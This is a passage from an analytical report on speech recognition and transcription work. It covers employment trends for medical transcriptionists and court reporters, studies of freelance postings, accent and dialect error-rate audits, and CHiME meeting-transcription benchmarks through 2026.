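The same hospital group could also go from 25 people to 12.5 without new software, by sending half of its dictation abroad or having doctors type half of the notes themselves. Either way, its own transcriptionists would receive only 5,000 hours of audio, and 5,000 × 4 ÷ 1,600 is again 12.5. A statistician therefore cannot tell from headcount alone whether the drop came from software, offshoring or doctors typing their own notes.

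National figures have the same limitation. Employment in May 2025 was 43% of its 1999 level. Suppose that American doctors produced 50% more documentation in 2025 than in 1999, and that the average transcriptionist worked the same hours. The transcription labour per unit of documentation would then be 0.43 ÷ 1.5, or about 29% of its 1999 level. Faster editing, offshoring and doctors writing their own notes would together have to account for the 71% reduction, but the employment counts do not show how much each contributed.

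The counts also treat a part-time job like a full-time one. About a third of medical transcriptionists worked part time in 2016. If employers cut hours before they cut staff, the labour they buy falls sooner than the number of jobs does.

The counts also don't show how an occupation shrinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a net loss of about 190 medical transcription jobs a year from 2025 to 2035, but also about 6,200 openings a year as workers retire or change occupation. With that much turnover, employers can reduce their staff by leaving some posts empty. The occupation may therefore decline with few layoffs, and newcomers can still find jobs in it.

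### Court reporters and captioners

The Bureau's figures show no comparable fall in court reporting, although the same warning about mixing series applies. The 2024 total of 17,700 includes self-employed people, who make up 26% of the occupation and often work for law firms at depositions. The survey of employers, which leaves them out, counted 12,870 court reporters and captioners in May 2025. Their absence explains nearly all of the difference, which could be mistaken for a loss of more than a quarter of the jobs in a year.

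Data USA, a website that republishes government statistics, however, shows a 17% fall in the number of people in this occupation, from 28,512 in 2018 to 23,550 in 2024. The 2024 estimates have wide margins of error, about 3,500 either way for women and 1,300 for men. If the 2018 estimate is equally rough, chance could explain most or all of the difference. The evidence therefore fits stability or a moderate decline, but not a collapse.

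Court reporters' pay suggests that demand for them continued. The median court reporter earned $47,700 in 2010, about 41% more than the median American worker. In 2025 the median for court reporters and captioners was $72,420, about 42% more. Medical transcriptionists' median pay was close to the national median in 2010 but far below it in 2025. If courts and law firms had been replacing reporters with cheap software, reporters' pay would probably have fallen relative to the national median too.

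But a shortage of reporters can also keep wages up, and some courts can't fill their vacancies. In that case, the headcount depends on how many people train for the work as well as how many the courts want. The category also combines courtroom reporters with captioners, so a gain in one group could hide a loss in the other.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its forecast of no change largely on government decisions. State and local budgets limit how many reporters courts can hire, while federal rules require captions on television and other media. The Bureau also expects an ageing population to need more live captioning. A lower word error rate would not directly change any of these, though it could make a court or a broadcaster more willing to try a cheaper alternative.

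### Freelance transcription

Official counts miss much of the freelance market. The survey of employers excludes self-employed people, so it does not count Rev's freelancers. People who type up podcasts or research interviews also fit neither of the two occupations the Bureau tracks here.

Piece rates make it hard to tell what machine drafts have done to freelancers' pay. Rev's 2026 rates for general transcribers come to $24 to $66 per audio hour. At four hours of work per audio hour, the transcriber earns between $6 and $16.50 an hour. If a machine draft halves the work and the rate stays the same, hourly pay doubles to between $12 and $33.

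A company could instead halve the rate for editing. The transcriber would earn the same per hour as before but need twice as much audio to fill the week, and the customer or the company would keep the whole saving. Medical transcriptionists paid by output face the same problem. In 1999 they earned 7 to 9 cents per 65-character line, so a fair rate for editing a line depended on how much time the draft saved.

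Job posts on online marketplaces give some evidence about demand. The most direct figure comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at OpenAI and at Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Data entry and transcription made up about 1.39% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2025 and 1.09% in the first half of 2026, a relative fall of 22%. Only four categories lost more share.

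The number of transcription and data entry posts could have risen even as their share fell, if the total number of posts had grown by more than about 28%. The category also combines two kinds of work, and data entry may account for most of the change. Both companies sell products that the findings could promote, but they called their comparison descriptive and did not claim to have measured replacement.

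ChatGPT does not look like the main substitute. Data entry and transcription accounted for 0.37% of the sampled conversations, about a third of the category's share of Upwork posts. Content writing accounted for 14.45% of conversations and 1.27% of posts. Customers who want a recording transcribed can use dedicated speech recognition instead, which the ChatGPT sample would not capture. Chin and colleagues name specialised software as one factor in which categories lose share.

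Economists have also compared freelance postings before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) grouped more than three million job postings from one global platform, covering January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 clusters of skills. They counted a cluster as substitutable if someone without expertise could use a language model to do the work about as well as a freelancer. Twelve clusters met that test. They judged another 45 to be unaffected and used them as the comparison group.

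Postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 7% after ChatGPT's launch. Demand in the unaffected clusters rose, so the fall relative to them was about 25%. It was concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks. This comparison assumes that, without ChatGPT, the groups would have kept moving in parallel, as they had before the launch. The clearest losses were in writing and translation, where posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59% and posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%.

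Demirci and colleagues made a similar comparison for work closer to transcription. They studied 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 and found that demand for jobs prone to automation fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers* reports a 13% fall for a group that covered data entry, audio and video editing, and social media post-production. Transcription resembles parts of that group, but the 13% is an average over very different jobs.

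The jobs that survived in the exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). After a similar shift in transcription, people would handle the difficult recordings and software the clear ones. The postings do not show that this has happened.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked freelancers on Upwork rather than job posts. Most jobs there are short and employers can hire quickly for a single task, they explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, so changes in demand show up sooner than in ordinary employment. Freelancers in the most exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the new tools arrived, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. The newspaper also quotes Upwork's analysts on a "long decline" in the platform's transcription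 and data entry posts.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the parity claim because their data start more than four years after it. They also measure change from the launch of a chatbot, so they cannot separate its effect from the effect of speech recognition products that improved or became cheaper in the same months. The 2026 Upwork figures are consistent with a shrinking market for freelance transcription, but they do not show what caused it or how many people lost work.

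### Forecasts and outcomes

Official forecasters repeatedly expected more medical transcriptionists than there turned out to be.

| Forecast by the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2001, for 2008 | Rapid growth from about 97,000 employees | 86,200 employees |
| Published 2012, for 2020 | Growth from 95,100 to 100,700 jobs | 49,530 employees |
| For 2016 to 2026 | A fall from 57,400 to about 55,400 jobs | 42,000 jobs by 2025 |

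The 2020 figure is a Bureau of Labor Statistics count of employees, so it excludes the self-employed people whom the forecast included. Adding 5% for them, as in 2016, would bring it to about 52,000, still roughly half of what the Bureau had expected. The third forecast correctly predicted a decline, but the occupation lost 27% of its jobs in nine years instead of 3% in ten.

In its 2001 forecast, the Bureau said that better speech recognition was "not expected to significantly reduce the need for these workers", because people would still have to review and correct the drafts. It was right that people would still correct drafts, but wrong to conclude that this would protect the number of jobs, because employers needed fewer people for the same dictation.

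The Bureau currently forecasts a 4% fall, from 42,000 jobs in 2025 to 40,200 in 2035. That is less than half a percent a year, compared with an average of 3.4% a year over the previous nine years. If the earlier rate continued, fewer than 30,000 jobs would remain in 2035. Employment could level off if hospitals have already made most of the cuts they can, since they have few transcriptionists left. But the Bureau's record on this occupation gives good reason to expect a larger fall than it forecasts.

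Teutloff and colleagues describe academic forecasts of automation as estimating whether replacement is technically feasible. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about half of the American labour force could be in occupations at risk of automation, while Arntz and colleagues, looking at the tasks within jobs, put fewer than 10% of jobs in the OECD's mostly rich member countries at high risk. Feasibility alone cannot predict how many people will be employed, which also depends on how much work customers order, what they pay for it and who must approve the result. Before software could match professional transcribers on Switchboard, hospitals had already found ways to manage with far fewer transcriptionists, while courts with access to the same technology kept their reporters.

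## Accents and dialects: tests on speakers outside the benchmark

Courts, hospitals and captioning companies have to transcribe whoever is speaking. Microsoft's Switchboard score came from 40 Americans, so it was weak evidence of how accurately a recogniser would transcribe a strong regional accent or a dialect with its own grammar. Researchers have since tested recognisers on such speech and found large differences in accuracy between groups of speakers.

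### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known of these tests, reported in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The 73 Black speakers lived in rural Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; or Rochester, New York. To varying degrees they spoke African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. The 42 white speakers lived in California. The team cut the interviews into short clips with one voice and little background noise, then matched 2,141 clips from each group by speaker age, gender and clip length.

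The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Even Microsoft's 15% for white speakers is more than twice the error rate of its research system on Switchboard, although this compares a commercial product with a research system.

The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. The software got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips but in only 1.6% of the white speakers'. The team submitted its paper in October 2019, so all these figures describe products that are now at least seven years old.

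The two groups also came from different parts of the country, so region could explain some of the gap. To check, a linguist counted features of African American English in 150 of the clips.

| Where the Black speakers lived | Dialect features per 100 words | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 9 | 31% |
| Rochester | 5 | 20% |

The two Californian groups had median error rates of 18% and 15%, close to Rochester's. Errors therefore rose with the amount of dialect in a person's speech, and Black speakers who used little of it got transcripts almost as accurate as white speakers'. The evidence is weak in places because only 13 people came from Rochester and the Princeville interviews were cassette recordings from 2004.

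### Pronunciation and grammar

Recognisers of that period combined a language model with an acoustic model that estimated which words fitted the sounds. Koenecke and colleagues checked both models for the source of the gap.

The researchers first checked vocabulary, because software cannot write a word outside its vocabulary. They listed every word that each system had written anywhere in the test and measured how much of the interviews each list covered. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of the words white speakers used, so vocabulary could not explain the gap.

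The companies' language models were secret, so the team tested public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model treats as reasonable continuations of a phrase. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. But some dialect constructions were much harder to predict, such as "he a pastor", which had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".

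Finally, the team found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said.

| System | Black speakers, same phrases | White speakers, same phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Because the words were identical, the difference had to come from how people said them. The team concluded that the acoustic models caused most of the gap.

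That test shows that pronunciation alone can produce a large gap, but it cannot measure what grammar adds, because it leaves out every phrase that only one group used. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the two separately. In 10,036 utterances from a larger version of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers, they compared the effects of two features of the dialect: dropping a consonant at the end of a word ("tes'" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("she happy"). The missing verb raised the word error rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in all five systems. The dropped consonant raised it by about 3 points at most, and in four of the systems that effect disappeared when they counted each utterance only once.

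The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the clips that Koenecke's linguist coded, the average speaker used 3.5 features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar, so a grammatical feature can cause more errors each time it occurs and still cause fewer overall. Some of those errors may also not matter to a reader. If software writes "she is happy" for "she happy", the scorer counts an inserted word even though the meaning is the same. Mojarad and Tang used small or older open models, with overall error rates between 28.5% and 56.4%, so their results are better evidence about the causes of errors than about the accuracy of the best current products.

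Both kinds of error probably start with the training data. If a pronunciation is rare in that data, the software tends to choose a different word that usually sounds closer to what the speaker said. Koenecke and colleagues thought that the companies had trained on too little speech from Black Americans. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) supports that explanation. The researchers used a dialect classifier to select recordings of African American English, then trained an existing recogniser further on them. This reduced the gap in error rates between that dialect and mainstream American English by 38.9%.

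More than half of the gap remained, however, and balanced training data does not guarantee equal results. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed better on some dialects than on others.

### How an average hides a group

A speech recognition system can have a low average error rate and still have a high rate for a minority of speakers. If speakers of one dialect say 1,000 of the 10,000 words in a test set, the error rate on their words counts for only a tenth of the average.

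| Speakers | Words | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 350 | 3.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A company could truthfully advertise an error rate of 5%. But in a court where dialect speakers say half the words, the rate would be about 9.4% (0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 3.9%), and for a defendant who speaks the dialect it would be 15%.

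The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. If dialect speakers had said only 100 of the 10,000 words, halving their error rate would lower the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Microsoft cut its error rate by about that much in 2017 by correcting confusions between "uh" and "uh-huh".

The usual test sets contain few such speakers. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that grammatical features such as the "be" that marks a habit in "he be working" are rare in Switchboard and other standard collections. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the technical reports for prominent recognisers and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations on English took any account of accent. One of those recognisers, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, has a 5% error rate on a public leaderboard, but the rate was nearly twice as high for people with Cantonese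 accents and for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

### How much of the gap has closed

Metzger and colleagues also tested whether newer software handles accents more equally. They ran 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings. Seven sets featured mostly people who speak English as a second language, and the eighth covered accents of the British Isles. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent with the highest average error rate.

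The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over the four years in only two of the eight sets. In one, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers was 10 points less accurate for them than for Americans. In the other, which contained the Irish speakers, the gap had widened again by the end of the period, and the newest system's gap was about equal to the four-year average.

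These results probably understate progress somewhat. The researchers chose the hardest accent in each set, and 16 systems are too few to detect a modest trend reliably. Several systems were also built for other purposes. Meta built its 2023 model, MMS, to cover far more languages, and on one set of sentences its error rate for Nkore speakers was 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model. A customer would have to test MMS on Nkore speakers to learn that it was unsuitable for them, because a later release date and a good average do not guarantee better results for a given accent.

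*A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) summarises a 2025 test of twenty systems that found little consistent difference by gender or age but notable differences by birthplace and first language. Serditova and Tang's own study used interviews with people from Newcastle, in north-east England. They tried four recognisers and kept the most accurate, Rev's commercial software set to British English, which still had an average error rate of 32%. They classified more than 3,000 errors that they could trace to the dialect, and most came from pronunciation. The accent's share of the 32% is unknown because the study has no comparison group from southern England and the figure includes errors due to noise or overlapping voices.

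None of these audits reran the 2020 clips on the same companies' current products, so they cannot show how far that gap has closed. For accents more generally, they show that gaps had narrowed in some cases but had not reliably closed by late 2025. They also leave out people with speech and language disorders such as aphasia, who face the further risk that the software will invent text.

### Yorkshire accents in police interviews

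The effect of these errors depends on how the transcript is used. Police in England and Wales record their interviews with suspects, and a clerk prepares a transcript. Courts often rely on the transcript without playing the recording. The clerks get little training and summarise long passages, so software that wrote down every word could be an improvement.

*Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (Harrington, 2023) tested whether software could produce a usable first draft of a transcript. Harrington, at the University of York, took 32 short utterances from mock interviews in which young men played drug-trafficking suspects. Two of the men had standard southern British accents and two had West Yorkshire accents. She added background noise to a copy of each utterance and ran both versions through commercial systems from Amazon,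 Google and Rev. Amazon's was the most accurate.

| Amazon's transcripts | Word error rate | Omitted words | Wrong words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, clean audio | 13.9% | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Southern, noisy audio | 15.4% | 26 | 14 | 0 |
| West Yorkshire, clean audio | 19.2% | 13 | 33 | 1 |
| West Yorkshire, noisy audio | 26.4% | 16 | 46 | 3 |

Noise raised the three systems' error rates by an average of 8 points, which was statistically significant. The difference between accents was not significant. With only two speakers per accent, one unusual voice can change the result. The software did about as well on the better Yorkshire speaker as on the worse southern one. In clean audio, Google's system made slightly fewer errors on Yorkshire speech than on southern speech.

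The kinds of error differed more clearly. Amazon's system mostly left words out for the southern speakers, and more than half of the omissions in clean audio were hesitations such as "um". For the Yorkshire speakers it mostly wrote wrong words. It replaced 16 of their content words in clean audio and 29 in noise, compared with 6 and 5 for the southern speakers. Many of these mistakes came from the accent. Yorkshire speakers say "muddy" with the vowel of "foot", and Amazon's system wrote "moody". Rev's system wrote "books" for "bus".

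A clerk would notice most of the nonsense, such as "bitter cutting chocolate stuff" for a remark about cutting and chopping with staff. Plausible errors are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. When one of the southern speakers said "I might have known them", Amazon's system wrote "him", which in a real interview could tie the suspect to a particular man.

A later York study, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley's *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, used a variant of Whisper to transcribe speech from 13 men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words. Of these wrong words, 32.4% changed the meaning but still made sense in context. That is about two per 100 words of speech, or some 15 in five minutes at 150 words a minute.

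People who check machine transcripts do not reliably remove the errors. In *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Harrington describes an experiment in which people corrected machine transcripts against the audio. The speaker had said "But yeah, no" and the software had written "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of the participants corrected it. Harrington attributes such misses to priming, in which people hear a line because they have read it and expect to hear it.

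### Court reporters and African American English

Human transcripts of the same kinds of speech can be badly wrong too. In one case Harrington describes, police believed a recording captured people discussing weights of drugs. An independent expert found that the speakers were talking about how much they could lift at the gym.

The strongest evidence on professionals comes from Philadelphia, where Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested working court reporters on African American English for *Testifying While Black* (2019). Jones and Kalbfeld describe the method in a blog post of the same name. The researchers recorded nine native speakers of the dialect reading sentences that people had really said, each with at least one of the dialect's grammatical features. They played the recordings to 27 reporters, a third of the city's official pool. The reporters heard every sentence twice, at high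 volume, with ten seconds of silence afterwards, and said the audio was better than what they were used to in court.

The city requires its reporters to be certified at 95% accuracy. On these sentences they got 82.9% of the words right, so they made more than three times the permitted number of errors. Only 59.5% of the sentences were entirely correct. In 31% of the sentences, the mistakes changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. One reporter wrote "he's Larry, man" for "he a delivery man". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), another mistook the "been" in "That cop partner been got transferred" for the name Ben. The stressed "been" means that the transfer happened long ago.

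Neither a court reporter's race nor their years in the job made a significant difference to accuracy. Jones and Kalbfeld attribute much of the problem to certification, which relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. A reporter can therefore pass with a high score and still be unprepared for many witnesses, much as a recogniser can score well on Switchboard and do badly on speakers from Newcastle.

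The reporters' 17% error rate is not directly comparable with the 35% that commercial software averaged in 2020, because the recordings were different. The Philadelphia sentences were dense with dialect grammar and came without context, while the software transcribed longer stretches of ordinary interviews. A fair comparison would give both the same recordings. It would also have to include people who know the dialect well, since expert transcribers produced the reference transcripts for the 2020 test. Even those experts marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers'.

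The reporters in the experiment also could not ask a speaker for clarification. Jones and Kalbfeld say, however, that courts officially encourage such questions but strongly discourage them in practice.

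## Noise, distance and overlapping speakers

In most of the accent tests, people spoke one at a time. Transcription workers often receive messier audio, such as a meeting recorded with a single device in the middle of a table. Software makes many more mistakes on that kind of audio, whatever accents the speakers have, and Microsoft's 2016 test included none of it.

### Telephones and rooms

A telephone's microphone sits a few centimetres from the caller's mouth, so the voice is much louder than anything else in the room. The Switchboard recordings also keep each caller on a separate channel, so the software receives one voice at a time even when both people talk at once. Microsoft's system did worst on the two CallHome speakers who shared a channel with someone else.

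A microphone across the room picks up the voice directly and then again, a fraction of a second later, as echoes off walls and furniture. These echoes overlap the sounds that follow, so the echo of a loud vowel can cover a quiet consonant, such as the "t" that separates "can't" from "can". The direct sound gets weaker as the speaker moves away while the echoes stay about as loud, so the problem grows with distance.

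Background noise also covers quiet sounds. The hiss of a frying pan, for example, overlaps in pitch with "s" and "f".

Overlapping speech is harder to handle than noise from a fan or a frying pan because the interfering sound is also speech. Software that expects a single speaker may leave out one person's words or combine words from both speakers into a sentence neither of them said.

Several microphones can reduce these problems. A voice reaches the nearest microphone slightly before the others, and software can use the delay to strengthen sound from one direction and suppress the rest.

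### The CHiME dinner parties

CHiME is a series of public competitions in recognising speech under difficult conditions. The early rounds had only one speaker at a time. In the third, in 2015, people read sentences aloud in noisy places, and the best of 26 systems cut the error rate from 33.4% to 5.8%, so noise was manageable when one person read from a script.

The fifth round, in 2018, was much harder. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of twenty dinner parties in real homes. At each party, four friends spent at least two hours cooking, eating and then sitting in another room. Six devices around the home, each with four microphones, recorded them. The friends could talk about anything and walk wherever they liked. The organisers banned television and commercial music for copyright reasons, so these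 homes were probably quieter than many.

Everyone also wore microphones in their ears, which allowed the effect of distance to be measured. On the same conversations, the organisers' most accurate system had an error rate of 81.3% with the distant microphones and 47.9% with the in-ear ones. Distance and the extra sound that a distant microphone picks up therefore added about 33 percentage points. The remaining errors had other causes, including casual speech and overlapping voices. The organisers also had only 40 hours of dinner-party speech for training, a small fraction of the telephone speech that Microsoft had used.

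Training on more speech of a different kind did not solve the problem. In *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend*, Kanda, Boeddeker and colleagues (2019) tested a recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, which had once held the record for transcribing them. Its error rate on the dinner parties was 62.1%, compared with 45.1% for one trained on the 40 hours of party speech.

When Kanda and colleagues added recording devices but kept the same recogniser, the error rate fell from 58.1% with one device to 48.8% with three and 46.5% with six. Few meeting rooms have six devices with four microphones each, so a customer with one recorder would get less accurate transcripts than the best published scores suggest.

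The organisers also gave these systems the start and end of every utterance and the speaker's name, which ordinary software does not get.

### Words under the wrong name

A transcript of a meeting is of limited use unless it shows who said what. The ordinary word error rate ignores speaker attribution.

Suppose Ana says "we should accept the offer" and Ben answers "no it is too low". A machine transcribes all ten words correctly but puts "no" at the end of Ana's line.

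| Speaker | Reference | Machine | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | we should accept the offer | we should accept the offer no | 1 insertion |
| Ben | no it is too low | it is too low | 1 deletion |

The ordinary word error rate is 0 / 10, or 0%. Recent CHiME rounds score each person's words separately, so the misplaced "no" counts twice, as an extra word for Ana and a missing word for Ben. The rate becomes (1 + 1) / 10, or 20%.

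A machine isn't given the speakers' names, so it labels them "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". The scoring software tries every way of matching labels to people and keeps the one that gives the fewest errors, so a transcript that always calls Ana "speaker 2" is not penalized for that label. The 2024 round added a time limit: a word counts as correct only if the machine places it within about five seconds of when the person said it.

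Double counting can produce very high error rates. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) randomly reassigned the speaker labels in correct transcripts of office meetings. The error rate was 114%, although every word was right.

Other testers count a misplaced word once. *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, adds the words placed under the wrong speaker to the words spoken while the software detected nobody talking, then divides the total by the number of words in the reference. By that rule, the machine's score on Ana and Ben is 10%. Anyone comparing two published scores for meeting software needs to check which rule produced each one.

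### Progress since 2018

The sixth round reused the dinner parties, and *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) introduced a version of the task without the marked utterances. Software had to detect when people spoke and identify who was speaking. The rounds of 2023 and 2024 kept this requirement and added other kinds of recordings. All the scores below come from the same two parties, which last about five hours in total.

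| System | Given the speakers and times? | Wrong speaker counts as an error? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' system, 2018 | Yes | No | 73.3% |
| Best entry, 2018 | Yes | No | 46.1% |
| Kanda and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | No | 41.6% |
| Best entries, 2023 and 2024 | No | Yes | Above 30% |

The fall in error rates since 2019 understates the progress in one respect, because the later systems had a harder task and were scored more strictly. But the later scoring also ignored fillers such as "uhm", which lowers the error rate somewhat. In 2024, about one word in three was still wrong or attributed to the wrong speaker. Most teams combined several recognisers to get these results, and one of the most efficient entries needed about two and a half seconds of computing for every second of audio.

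Cornell and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to working out who is speaking. In an optional part of the 2023 round, teams could use a correct record of who spoke when, which noticeably lowered their error rates on the dinner parties. The best systems improved much less with this information on two-person interviews. Software usually separates the voices before transcribing them, so if it counts three guests when there are four, it treats two people as one and the mistake affects every later step.

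The amount of overlapping speech alone cannot explain the dinner-party scores. Two or more people talk at once 27% of the time at the test parties and 30% of the time in a set of office meetings from the 2024 round. Some of those meetings have eight participants, yet the best system's error rate on the set was only about 11%. The meetings last about six minutes, take place in one room, and have an actor who keeps the discussion on topic. The parties last more than two hours, and the guests cook and wander between rooms. Those differences probably account for most of the gap.

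The ninth and latest round has an even harder test. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of up to eight people seated in one room, holding up to four conversations at once. A camera in the middle recorded them with a single channel of sound. Systems that used only the sound had error rates above 100%. A system that also used video of the speakers' faces, including their lip movements, had an error rate of 49.9%. In 2026 two of the competing teams reported about 31% and 34% on the same development recordings. The organisers told the software where each person's face was, so it did not have to count the speakers.

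### Accuracy in 2026

Scores on clear speech are now very low. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed the following results in late November 2026:

| System | Company | Word error rate | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | $2.82 |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | $3.33 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | $1.67 |
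| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | $5.00 |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | $4.50 |
| Rev AI | Rev | 5.9% | $3.33 |

Microsoft's price works out at less than a fifth of a cent per minute, compared with the 3 to 7 cents that Faria and colleagues paid in 2022. However, buyers can't always predict accuracy from a system's name, because the error rate of Whisper Large v3 ranged from 4.1% to 10.1% depending on which company ran it.

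These averages come from about eight hours of English. Speech addressed to voice agents, such as a customer asking for a payment plan, gets half the weight, and debates in the European Parliament get a quarter. The hardest material, six corporate earnings calls with technical language and some overlapping speakers, gets only the remaining quarter.

Until February 2026, the average also included recordings from a single distant microphone in AMI, a collection of office meetings. Artificial Analysis removed them because of problems with the reference transcripts. The reason was sensible, but the headline score no longer covers speech recorded from across a room.

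Results on individual test sets show the range better. The first three figures below are the best in Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), and the rest come from Cornell and colleagues' review.

| Recordings | Lowest error rate | Wrong speaker counts as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to voice agents | 1.6% | No |
| European Parliament | 1.7% | No |
| Earnings calls | 4.1% | No |
| Short office meetings, 2024 | About 11% | Yes |
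| AMI office meetings | Above 20% | Yes |
| Dinner parties | Above 30% | Yes |

The stricter scoring accounts for part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The lower figures are also older and come from research systems, so the leading products of late 2026 might do better.

In January 2026, general-purpose models did worse than the research systems on AMI. Wizwand's *Joint ASR and Diarization on AMI SDM English (test)*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores from that month for the single distant microphone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 36%, including speaker errors, and Whisper Large v3 had 44% when paired with separate software for labelling speakers. Both models are well behind the current leaders, and some of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the AMI transcripts.

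The Open ASR Leaderboard is broader and concentrates on software that anyone can download. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), it covered 86 systems and 12 sets of recordings by March 2026, with a separate ranking for long recordings. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* reports that Canary-Qwen and two models from IBM and Microsoft had the lowest error rates in English in late 2025. The leaderboard's developers caution that neither a single set of recordings nor word error rate alone is enough to judge a system.

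Companies have begun to compete on speaker attribution too. In 2016, Microsoft listed distinguishing speakers as an unsolved problem. In September 2026, it presented speaker labels as a new feature of its latest transcription model (*MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model*, 2026). Artificial Analysis has added a ranking for attribution, based on 97 conversations with two to eight speakers. The problem remains unsolved. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* compares five leading programs that work out who is speaking when, using nearly 200 hours of audio in several languages. The best, PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2%, and the most common cause of error was speech the software failed to detect.

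### The missing human score

The CHiME studies do not report how accurately people transcribe the distant recordings, and Artificial Analysis publishes no human score for its tests. The transcribers who wrote the reference transcripts for the dinner parties listened to the in-ear microphones, which gave them far better audio than the software had. The organisers still gave them a tag for speech too unclear to transcribe. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (2026), another part of the ninth round, collected responses from human listeners, but used them to judge software that makes conversation clearer for people with hearing loss.

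A fair comparison would give professional transcribers the same distant recordings, without the in-ear audio, and score their speaker labels as well as their words. Until someone does this, an error rate of 30% does not show that software is worse than a professional on this audio, because professionals might also do badly. A transcriber working from a recording made across the room cannot turn towards a speaker and watch their lips, as a guest at the table can.

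### How much acoustics still explains

In 2018, bad acoustics were a good reason to doubt that software could take over transcribing group conversations. They still are for long, informal gatherings recorded with distant microphones. The reason is weaker for short office meetings and weakest for a single speaker with a good microphone.

That order does not match the employment record closely. A doctor dictating a report is one person speaking into a nearby microphone, which is acoustically closer to a telephone call than to a dinner party. Medical transcription lost more than half its jobs, so good acoustics may have made automation easier there. But courts could avoid much of the problem by giving each speaker a microphone, although poor equipment still spoils some recordings. Acoustics alone therefore can't explain why court reporters kept their jobs.

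Some customers also don't need an accurate transcript. Cornell and colleagues had one language model summarise the office meetings from each system's transcript and a second model grade the summaries. Summaries from transcripts with error rates above 50% were graded about as highly as those from the best transcripts, which had error rates of around 11%. The grades fell clearly when the researchers deleted half the words at random. Automatic grading is a rough measure, and the researchers warn against using summaries to judge transcription. Still, software may be good enough for routine minutes long before it can produce a reliable word-for-word record.

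## Medical dictation: from typing to editing

Other doctors and nurses act on the diagnoses and doses in a medical report, so it has to be far more accurate than routine minutes. Many hospitals that adopted speech recognition therefore kept paying transcriptionists to correct its output.

### Three ways to produce a note

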